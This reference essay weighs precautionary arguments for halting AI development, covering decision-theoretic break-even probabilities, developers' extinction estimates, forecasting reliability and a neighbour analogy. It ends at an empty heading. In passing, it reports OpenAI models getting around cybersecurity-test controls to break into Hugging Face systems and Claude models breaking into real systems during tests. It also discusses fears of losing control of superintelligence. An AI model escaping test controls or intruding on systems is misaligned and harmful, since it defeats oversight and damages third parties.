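# Precautionary arguments for halting technologies whose developers acknowledge catastrophic risk

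## What precautionary principles say and when they call for a halt

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible serious harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. Lawmakers and regulators have written such rules since the 1970s, first for pollution and later for chemicals, food and genetically modified crops. Weak versions rule out uncertainty as a reason for inaction, while strong versions prohibit an activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

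In 2026 an argument close to the strong version became common in debates about advanced AI. That September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it raised a question for lawmakers, investors and the public: why race toward a technology that its own builders think could destroy us? Many people answer that nobody should. Their argument, the argument from acknowledged risk, is that if a technology's developers say it might cause a catastrophe, the world should halt it, whatever the probability. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and a "halt" means stopping development, temporarily or permanently, rather than slowing or regulating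 it.

The argument draws much of its authority from the older principles. Most of those, on their own wording, do not require a halt.

### From *Vorsorge* to Wingspread

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means care in advance. In the 1970s, German lawmakers banned substances they suspected of damaging forests and polluting seas while the evidence was still inconclusive. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, date the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when North Sea countries adopted a version of it for pollutants.

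Precautionary principles are largely a response to past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The strong version of the precautionary principle appeared in United Nations texts before the weak one. The UN General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* in 1982 by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions; the United States cast the only vote against (Sands and Galizzi, *UN General Assembly Resolution 37/7 on a World Charter for Nature*, 2012). Paragraph 11(b) requires the proponents of a risky activity to show that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature. It then adds the much stricter condition that "where potential adverse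 effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Taken literally, that condition would stop almost anything new, because people rarely understand a new activity's potential effects fully.

Ten years later, governments agreed to a weaker principle. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite gaps in the science as grounds for putting off "cost-effective measures". A government that declines to act because action is too expensive has not breached the principle. Turner and Hartzell point out that a polluter who does nothing and never mentions uncertainty has not breached it either.

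Activists and academics pushed for a return to the strong version. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, which the organisers took to mean that those responsible "must vouch for its harmlessness". The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) repeated Rio's sentence almost word for word, but dropped "cost-effective" and first demanded that proponents prove harmlessness.

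According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders who say "prove it safe" usually mean that proponents must show safety to some agreed standard before they start, instead of opponents having to show harm to an agreed standard to stop them. Critics often hear the phrase as a demand for absolute certainty, which no technology could meet. Requiring companies to show safety also gives them a reason to pay for studies that they may prefer to avoid when their products count as safe until proven otherwise.

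Precautionary principles usually don't specify the standard of proof or the stage at which it applies. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants "proof of safety" from AI developers before they deploy a product. Such a rule is strong, but it governs only release, so a developer could keep building a system that it had no permission to sell. The rule would therefore do little to reassure anyone who thinks the danger begins in the laboratory.

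### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found that all these wordings share a common structure, and Turner and Hartzell summarise his analysis. Every precautionary principle has a harm condition (which damage matters), a knowledge condition (how much we must know about the link between the activity and the damage) and a remedy (what to do once both conditions hold). Changing any of the three produces a different principle.

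| | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, World Charter, 1982 | Significant risk to nature | Potential effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures on that ground |
| SEHN, Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures; proponent bears the burden of proof |
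| Argument from acknowledged risk | Human extinction or similar | The developers say it might happen | Halt |

The bottom row has the most demanding harm condition in the table and a very undemanding knowledge condition. There is a reasonable case for requiring less evidence in regulation than in research. Scientists guard mainly against false alarms, because accepting a false claim misleads later work. But a regulator who wrongly declares a substance safe may get people killed, so many defenders of precaution would rather regulators err toward false alarms.

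It is hard to decide how much evidence of harm a precautionary principle should require. The bioethicist David Resnik says a threat must be plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for it, such as precedent or coherence with what is already known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on his view, a threat can be plausible even when people think it almost impossible. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity, but if regulators must first have solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for.

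In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts conflict and the human future is at stake, we should give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell complain that he never said how much greater. Other critics object that habitually discounting good news distorts people's beliefs and so does harm in the long run. One reply is that Jonas's rule suits officials deciding what to permit, while scientists can go on weighing the evidence evenly.

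The remedy matters most for a halt. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and repairing it afterwards. Extinction can't be repaired, but it can be made less likely while the work continues, and AI developers say they are doing this. A precautionary argument for a halt therefore also needs the claim that the available safety work is not good enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people want of them), came close to granting this in his answer to Coxon. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and adds that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual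 work.

### The break-even probability

Decision theorists speak of *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, and of *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none. They speak of *ignorance* when they cannot even list the outcomes. The European Environment Agency argued in 2001 that even a sophisticated risk assessment always leaves some ignorance, which makes surprise inevitable.

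The standard tool for risk is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a technology has probability p of ending in catastrophe, with a loss C, and otherwise brings a benefit B. Suppose also that a halt brings neither the loss nor the benefit.

| | All goes well (probability 1 − p) | Catastrophe (probability p) |
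|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | B | −C |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)B − pC, and a halt is worth nothing. Going ahead is the better choice while (1 − p)B is larger than pC, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + C).

With B = 1 and C = 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. The project has a positive expected value at a probability of 0.5% and a negative one at 2%.

People who disagree about p may still agree about the decision. If their estimates run from 2% to 20% and the limit is 1%, they should all want a halt. At high probabilities, an ordinary expected-value calculation can justify a halt without a special principle. At 10%, going ahead has a negative expected value if the catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as the benefit is good. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure and that ratio therefore has reason to halt without a principle that applies "whatever the probability".

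The table is too simple for real halts in at least two ways. First, it assumes that a halt removes the danger. If one company stops and others carry on, some probability q of the same catastrophe remains, and a halt is worth −qC. The limit on p then rises to (B + qC)/(B + C). With the same numbers and q at 1%, the limit goes from 1% to just under 2%. The case for a halt depends on how much danger it removes, so a halt by everyone can be justified when a halt by one firm is not, even if p is the same.

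The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Economists since Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) have attached an extra value to reversible choices when more knowledge is expected, because an irreversible choice cannot be revised in light of it. If p is 0.5%, below the 1% limit, going ahead at once is worth 0.995 − 0.495, or 0.5. Now suppose that a moratorium (a halt that lasts until stated conditions are met) would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, but the delay would cause a loss of d. Developers would go ahead only if the technology was safe, so the moratorium is worth 0.995 − d. It is the better choice if d is below 0.495, or about half of the whole benefit. A temporary halt can therefore make sense at probabilities too low to justify a permanent one, although real research seldom gives so clear an answer, and a delay that yields no knowledge is a pure loss.

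Jonas's rule can also be included in the calculation as an extra weight on the loss. Multiplying C by ten lowers the limit from 1% to about 0.1%. Jonas doesn't say how much heed to give the bad prognosis, so his rule doesn't determine where the limit lies.

### Rules that leave probability out

Increasing C, the harm from the catastrophe, lowers the probability limit but never to zero. If the catastrophe is 999,999 times as bad as the benefit is good, the limit is one in a million, and going ahead still has the higher expected value at any probability below that. A rule that halts a technology regardless of probability therefore needs either an infinite C or a refusal to trade catastrophe against benefits at all.

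If C is infinite, a halt that carried even the tiniest chance of an infinite loss would come out as badly as going ahead, a problem familiar from Pascal's wager. Most philosophers who want to leave probability out instead refuse to weigh the catastrophe against the benefits. The oldest way to do so is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table above, the worst outcome is −99 for going ahead and 0 for halting, so a follower of maximin halts at any p above zero.

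As a general rule maximin is hard to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simple counterexample:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 |

Maximin favours Option 1 because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for Option 2. If Scenario 1 has a probability of 99%, this means choosing an expected value of 6.99 over one of 14.9 to gain one point in the unlikely scenario. Maximin's defenders reply that they never meant it for such cases, and Stephen Gardiner has restricted it to a narrow class of decisions.

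A rival rule, minimax regret, takes some account of the benefits lost by halting a technology. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best option in that scenario, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If a halted technology would have been safe, the regret is B; if going ahead leads to catastrophe, the regret is C. The rule therefore favours a halt whenever C is larger than B, again regardless of p.

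The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated the simplest version, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. This rule formalizes the phrase "whatever the probability" in the argument from acknowledged risk. It doesn't rank the remaining options, and if halting also has a non-zero probability of such an outcome, no options remain. Peterson himself thinks strong precautionary principles are incoherent, as does the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

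The moral arguments for refusing the trade are better than the bare rules suggest. Jonathan Aldred holds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Simon Caney, writing on climate change, argues from human rights: if one course might plausibly violate basic rights and another would not, we must take the other, regardless of how likely the violation is. Catriona McKinnon compares the worst cases of acting and not acting on the climate. The worst case of acting is money wasted on needless precautions, while the worst case of not acting is a planet on which survival is very difficult, if possible at all. She thinks justice forbids leaving later generations exposed to that second outcome, even if we can't assign it a probability.

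All three require less than Peterson's rule would. The threat must be plausible, not merely possible, and for Caney and McKinnon the worst outcome of the cautious option must be tolerable. Whether a halt to AI meets that second condition is a factual question that depends on what people would lose by it and what others would build in the meantime.

### The argument from acknowledged risk

Stated as premises, the argument is short:

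1. The developers of a technology say that it might cause a catastrophe.
2. If the developers of a technology say that it might cause a catastrophe, its development should stop, whatever the probability.
3. Therefore its development should stop.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is documented for AI. The dispute is over premise 2, which people support in three ways that are easy to confuse with one another.

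On the *evidence reading*, the developers' statement is a reason to believe that the danger is real. They know the technology better than outsiders do, and companies do not normally advertise that their products may kill customers. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) argues partly along these lines that if the developers are right that AI has "a decent chance" of killing everyone, halting it should be uncontroversial. But a decent chance is a probability, and on this reading the developers' statement matters because it raises a reasonable estimate of p, perhaps past the limit. The argument must therefore drop the phrase "whatever the probability". The reading also depends on the developers' honesty, which LaBossiere doubts. He notes that alarming people might bring them benefits, including regulation that keeps out smaller competitors and a reputation for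 building something immensely powerful.

On the *belief reading*, it is wrong to go on doing what you believe might kill everyone, whether or not you are right. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to arguing from this reading alone in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence, but he is appalled that people who believe in such a danger carry on, and he wants them stopped. He does not call for a halt to all AI, only for the companies to stop extending agents that run for days without supervision and with access to hacking tools. He also expects those agents to do serious harm short of extinction, so his case does not rest on the developers' beliefs alone.

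The belief reading still applies if the developers are mistaken about the danger, but not if they are lying, since then there is no belief to condemn. Oddly, it also covers a worried developer and exempts a rival who builds the same machine and thinks it harmless. Even if the worried developer acts wrongly, justifying a halt to the technology requires another premise, about when outsiders may stop people because of what they believe. LaBossiere would stop even a deluded developer, but he concedes that one might let the developer continue if one knew the danger was imaginary. He replies that nobody knows this about AI, which makes his argument depend once again on the danger itself.

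On the *possibility reading*, any possibility of catastrophe is enough to call for a halt. Manson calls this the "catastrophe principle". It applies when the harm would be catastrophic, and its knowledge condition is only that, for all anyone knows, the harm could happen. Only on this reading does the phrase "whatever the probability" affect the conclusion, and the argument then needs either an infinite loss or a refusal to make trade-offs.

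Popular versions seldom specify which reading is meant. When AI executives signed a statement about extinction in 2023, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why they did not just stop if they seriously thought so. This is the belief reading, and the article anticipated the usual reply that less scrupulous people would carry on. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, from September 2026, fits two readings, because "think" refers to the makers' belief and "could" to the bare possibility.

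Someone who relies on the evidence reading needs to know how the developers arrived at their numbers and how good their judgement has been before. For the belief reading, it is enough to know that the developers are sincere. Neither inquiry matters on the possibility reading, and the developers' admission hardly matters either, because a stranger's remark would establish a bare possibility just as well. Anyone who holds that reading must also support halting every other technology for which a catastrophe is conceivable, or else explain what sets AI apart, and it is hard to see how they could do so without mentioning how likely the catastrophe is.

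## What AI developers have said about catastrophe, and what it proves

The heads of three leading AI companies publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which consists of a short preamble and a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

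More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and was leading AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed by the day of publication. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said he wanted the statement to be short enough to unite people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies.

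The statement is weak evidence of what any signatory thought. It contains no probability, date or call for a halt, so someone who put the risk at 0.5% could have signed it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. In the same month, Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and he and two colleagues proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

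### Who gave which figure

The numbers come from individuals. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That description includes extinction but might also include many other outcomes, and he gave no date.

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. In his posts, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives softened their language for the press.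 He was reporting other people's beliefs and gave no odds. Coxon told *Wired* that a security breach in July had helped prompt him to speak, according to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. In that breach, OpenAI models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

Evan Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, with no upper limit. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Other insiders agreed with Coxon without giving a number. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI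 who was returning to a safety role there, said that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

Three weeks later, Geoffrey Irving gave a much higher estimate. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and called for a pause. His "two to 10 years" refers to when he thinks human actions will settle the outcome, not when the deaths would occur.

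| | Stated | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Hinton | After 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within thirty years |
| Coxon | September 2026 | None | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Irving | October 2026 | About 50% | "We all die" | No date; actions over 2–10 years decide |

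Most reports of Hinton's estimate leave out its thirty-year limit, which appears in an essay by Andrew Doyle. Opinions vary more widely than the table suggests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Even careful writers merge these claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which adds an outcome and a date. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) criticises the false authority of such numbers, but changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

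"Catastrophe" is just as easy to misread. A panel of experts described by the University of Queensland (2026) judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results if nobody acts over the next five years. The panel counted more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy as catastrophic, so its figure is not equivalent to Hubinger's similar-sounding estimate. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000, so the loss C in the break-even formula would be far smaller than for extinction, and the same 10% would justify much less.

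### What insiders are in a position to know

AI developers have been mostly right about the speed of progress, which is one reason to take their warnings seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Believing their forecasts would still have been more accurate than dismissing them as hype.

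Besides speed, an extinction estimate depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, and nobody has a track record of predicting either. Insiders can disagree even about events they have studied closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and attributed this mostly to operational failures. By September, Hall reports, the company was emphasising the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, considers the incidents so far mainly security problems of a kind his profession knows how to work on.

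Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is better testimony than his 10% estimate, because it describes the current state of research he leads and doesn't require a forecast.

### The marketing objection

People usually give more weight to an admission that could harm the speaker's interests. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion. Hall says no public relations team would have approved the post. Coxon gave up his job. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that insiders were scared, not doing clever marketing.

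Many people still thought the developers' warnings were marketing. The writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, in which the danger proves their brilliance. He complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the companies may have come to believe their own myth, in which case their sincerity is weak evidence that the danger is real.

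The regulatory-capture objection is about who gains from the remedy. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the 2023 statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) warned that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that would further entrench their own power. Licensing is the obvious example, since a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a newcomer.

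*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) tells a story about a forecaster with an ulterior motive. Louis XI of France was planning to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king.

These objections apply much more to some speakers than to others. An executive who warns of extinction and proposes a licensing regime may well gain from both. It is harder to see what a company about to sell shares gains when an employee announces that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Commercial interest also does not explain the statements of Coxon, who left, or Irving, who was at a government institute before he published his estimate and who wants development paused.

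Selection is a better explanation for Hubinger's and Irving's concern. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can transform the world, which makes it easy to believe that it might do so disastrously. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which a high p(doom) signals commitment. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is also unlikely to choose a career in preventing it. Hubinger and Irving may therefore be honest and well informed but still represent a group that would have been worried whatever the facts were.

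### How far a warning should move anyone

Bayes' theorem shows what these objections do to the evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that developers would warn of catastrophe if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would do so if it were not. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. If developers would warn with probability 60% when the danger is real and 20% when it is not, the ratio is 3. Their warning then raises the odds to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

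If developers would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, to attract investors or because only worried people take the job, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the estimate stays at 5%. In that case silence would have been uninformative too, which critics seldom mention. With the 60% and 20% above, silence would have lowered the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%. Anyone who would have been reassured if the developers had all called their work safe is using a ratio above 1, and so can't consistently dismiss the warnings completely.

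Several warnings provide roughly as much evidence as one if they all repeat the same line of reasoning. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 5% probability to 59%. But warnings from people who worked at the same companies, read the same arguments and replied to the same post are not independent.

Whether a developer's warning changes the decision depends on a person's earlier estimate of the risk. In the earlier break-even example, where catastrophe was 99 times as bad as the benefit was good, a halt was the better choice above 1%. Someone who started at 5% was already over that limit, but a warning with a ratio of 3 would move someone from 0.38% to 1.1%, just above it. Developers' testimony can therefore settle the matter for people whose estimates are not far below the limit, so they have the most reason to find out whether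 the ratio is 3 or 1.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the starting figure as well. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past events for AI. Astronomers can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

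They also show why an ordinary forecasting record wouldn't help. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on events with a true probability under 1%. With the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. By the same scaling, it would take on the order of ten thousand to expose a forecaster who never goes below 10%.

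Hinton, whom journalists often cite in support of the high figures, largely agrees. He called 10% "not unreasonable" in September 2026 but added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He told CNN that people who give such numbers are making a wild guess.

The most thorough attempt to get better estimates of the risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 domain experts and superforecasters make predictions and try to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. Few participants changed their minds. The Institute later brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI. The concerned group put the risk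 by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given 8.6%. The most accurate participants held no consistent view about extinction, so the tournament has not shown which group's estimate of that risk to trust, even though the experts did better on AI.

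The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's newer panel, which answered a different question in May and June 2026: how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population? The experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so their probability of extinction cannot be higher than these figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is more than five times the panel's figure for a lesser disaster by 2050. In September the institute asked four leading AI models almost the same question, and their median forecasts were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050.

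Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such risk estimates, and that doing so would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, while strong precautionary principles place it on whoever wants to do the risky thing. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risk.

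People who give a p(doom) rarely say what they assume people will do about the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was certain we would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, a developer who gives a figure of 10% might already be assuming years of further safety work, or even a pause. To decide whether to halt development, we need to compare the probability of catastrophe if it continues with the probability if it stops.

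*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) recommends that experts report their ignorance separately, by giving three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are of catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how much they don't know. An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a firm view that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is almost total ignorance with the same ratio of evidence for and against. If the limit on acceptable risk is 1%, the first answer is grounds for a halt. The second gives firm evidence for only a 0.1% chance but doesn't rule out a chance of nearly 100%, so the limit doesn't settle whether to halt. Irving is nearer the second expert, since he says he claims no precision and offers 50% partly to show how many basic questions remain open.

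### Would sincere signatories shut down their data centres?

Critics of the 2023 statement often say that its signatories could not have meant it, because they kept building AI. The argument goes back to a narrower claim in an article by Lazar and colleagues on the fast.ai website. They argued that if the signatories believed "existing AI systems or their immediate successors" might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. But they thought most signatories probably saw the danger as some way off and dependent on an unforeseeable scientific advance. Someone who held that view could sign sincerely and keep working.

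That defence was easier to accept in 2023. Christiano now speaks of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, current systems could not cause such a loss of control, but people who share Christiano's view may well think the next generation could.

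Even then, whether a company should shut down alone depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose its leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the company continues. With the earlier values of 1 for the benefit and 99 for the loss, stopping alone is better if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.9 percentage points. This assumes that the benefits disappear when the company stops. If rivals would deliver them anyway, stopping is better if it reduces the danger at all. A sincere leader can therefore justify continuing only by believing that the company adds almost nothing to the danger, or that the world is safer with it competing. Every competitor has a motive to believe the latter about itself. Coxon, who had worked at two of these companies, wrote that neither was acting responsibly.

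A leader who accepts that reasoning cannot use it to oppose a halt that binds everyone. Support for a collective slowdown, which some company leaders voiced in September 2026, is therefore a fairer test of sincerity than whether a company keeps its data centres running. The fast.ai argument also supports a halt less than its users suppose, because the evidence and belief readings both require the developers to be sincere.

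## The neighbour analogy: stopping people because of what they believe

LaBossiere tries to justify stopping AI developers without first settling whether their warnings are true. In his view, developers who say that AI may kill everyone are either lying, right, or sincerely mistaken. He imagines a neighbour with a home project that has a decent chance of blowing up and killing everyone nearby. The neighbourhood should obviously stop him. LaBossiere thinks it should also stop a neighbour whose project is harmless, if he insists that it could kill everyone and refuses to stop working on it.

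He spends the least time on the possibility that the developers are lying. A false alarm would be one more unethical act by an industry that he thinks has committed many, and he hopes this is the true explanation. He doesn't ask for a halt on that ground, and a lie alone wouldn't justify one, since the natural remedy is to correct or punish whoever told it. He does point out that developers might privately think AI is safe, say it is dangerous, and turn out to be right by accident. In that case, the reason to stop them would be the danger rather than the lie.

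### When the project is dangerous

Almost everyone would stop a neighbour whose project might really destroy the street. The justification is that nobody may impose a serious chance of death on people who haven't agreed to it. This doesn't depend on what the neighbour believes. If he thought he was building a harmless heater, the people next door would have just as much reason to switch it off.

People needn't be sure before they intervene. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), discusses a man who sets out to punish someone privately for a supposed wrong. If the chance that he is mistaken is high enough, the accused person's protectors may hold him off while they find out whether he is right, which amounts to a small moratorium.

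Nozick couldn't say how probable a harm must be before an act that risks it may be forbidden. One proposal is to forbid any act whose expected harm to someone reaches a fixed amount. But in Nozick's natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates a person's rights, so that amount could hardly be more than a penny's worth of harm. The rule would then probably forbid driving past someone's house.

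LaBossiere's analogy avoids this difficulty because the neighbour's project doesn't benefit the street. This makes B zero in the break-even formula, so the limit on p is also zero and any chance of an explosion is reason enough to stop him. This is why "whatever the probability" sounds reasonable in his case. If he were making insulin for the diabetics on the street, people would want to know how likely the explosion was. AI developers say their work will bring very large benefits. They may be wrong, but the analogy can't show this because it leaves benefits out.

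The analogy is more accurate about who bears the risk. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each of them gains the same freedom in return. Drivers endanger one another on roughly these terms. The people on the neighbour's street gain no such freedom in return, and neither do most of the people whom a handful of AI companies may endanger.

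### When the neighbour is sincerely mistaken

LaBossiere gives two separate reasons for stopping a neighbour whose fears are false. The rest of us may not know they are false, and it would be unethical to let someone go on "trying to kill everyone", even if he has no chance of succeeding.

The better reason for stopping a mistaken neighbour is that the people on his street don't know he is mistaken, but this makes his case much like that of a dangerous neighbour. Suppose he says his machine has a 10% chance of exploding. The people on the street think there is a one in five chance that he is right, and no danger if he is wrong, so their own estimate should be 2%. If the project is valuable enough to justify a risk of up to 1%, they should stop him. If an engineer then inspects the machine and their confidence in him falls to one in fifty, their estimate drops to 0.2% and they should let him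 continue. In both cases, his belief matters only as evidence of the danger. This is consistent with LaBossiere's concession that one might leave a neighbour alone if one knew his project was harmless.

The other reason depends on a distinction moral philosophers draw between acts that are wrong given the facts and acts that are wrong given what the agent believes. A man who stirs sugar into his aunt's tea, thinking it is arsenic, does her no harm, but he has tried to murder her and we would think very badly of him. A man who stirs in arsenic, thinking it is sugar, has done something terrible, perhaps through no fault of his own. The mistaken neighbour resembles the first man because his act is wrong only given his beliefs. Anyone who relies on this reason has to show that this kind of wrongness entitles other people to stop him.

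### Recklessness and impossible attempts

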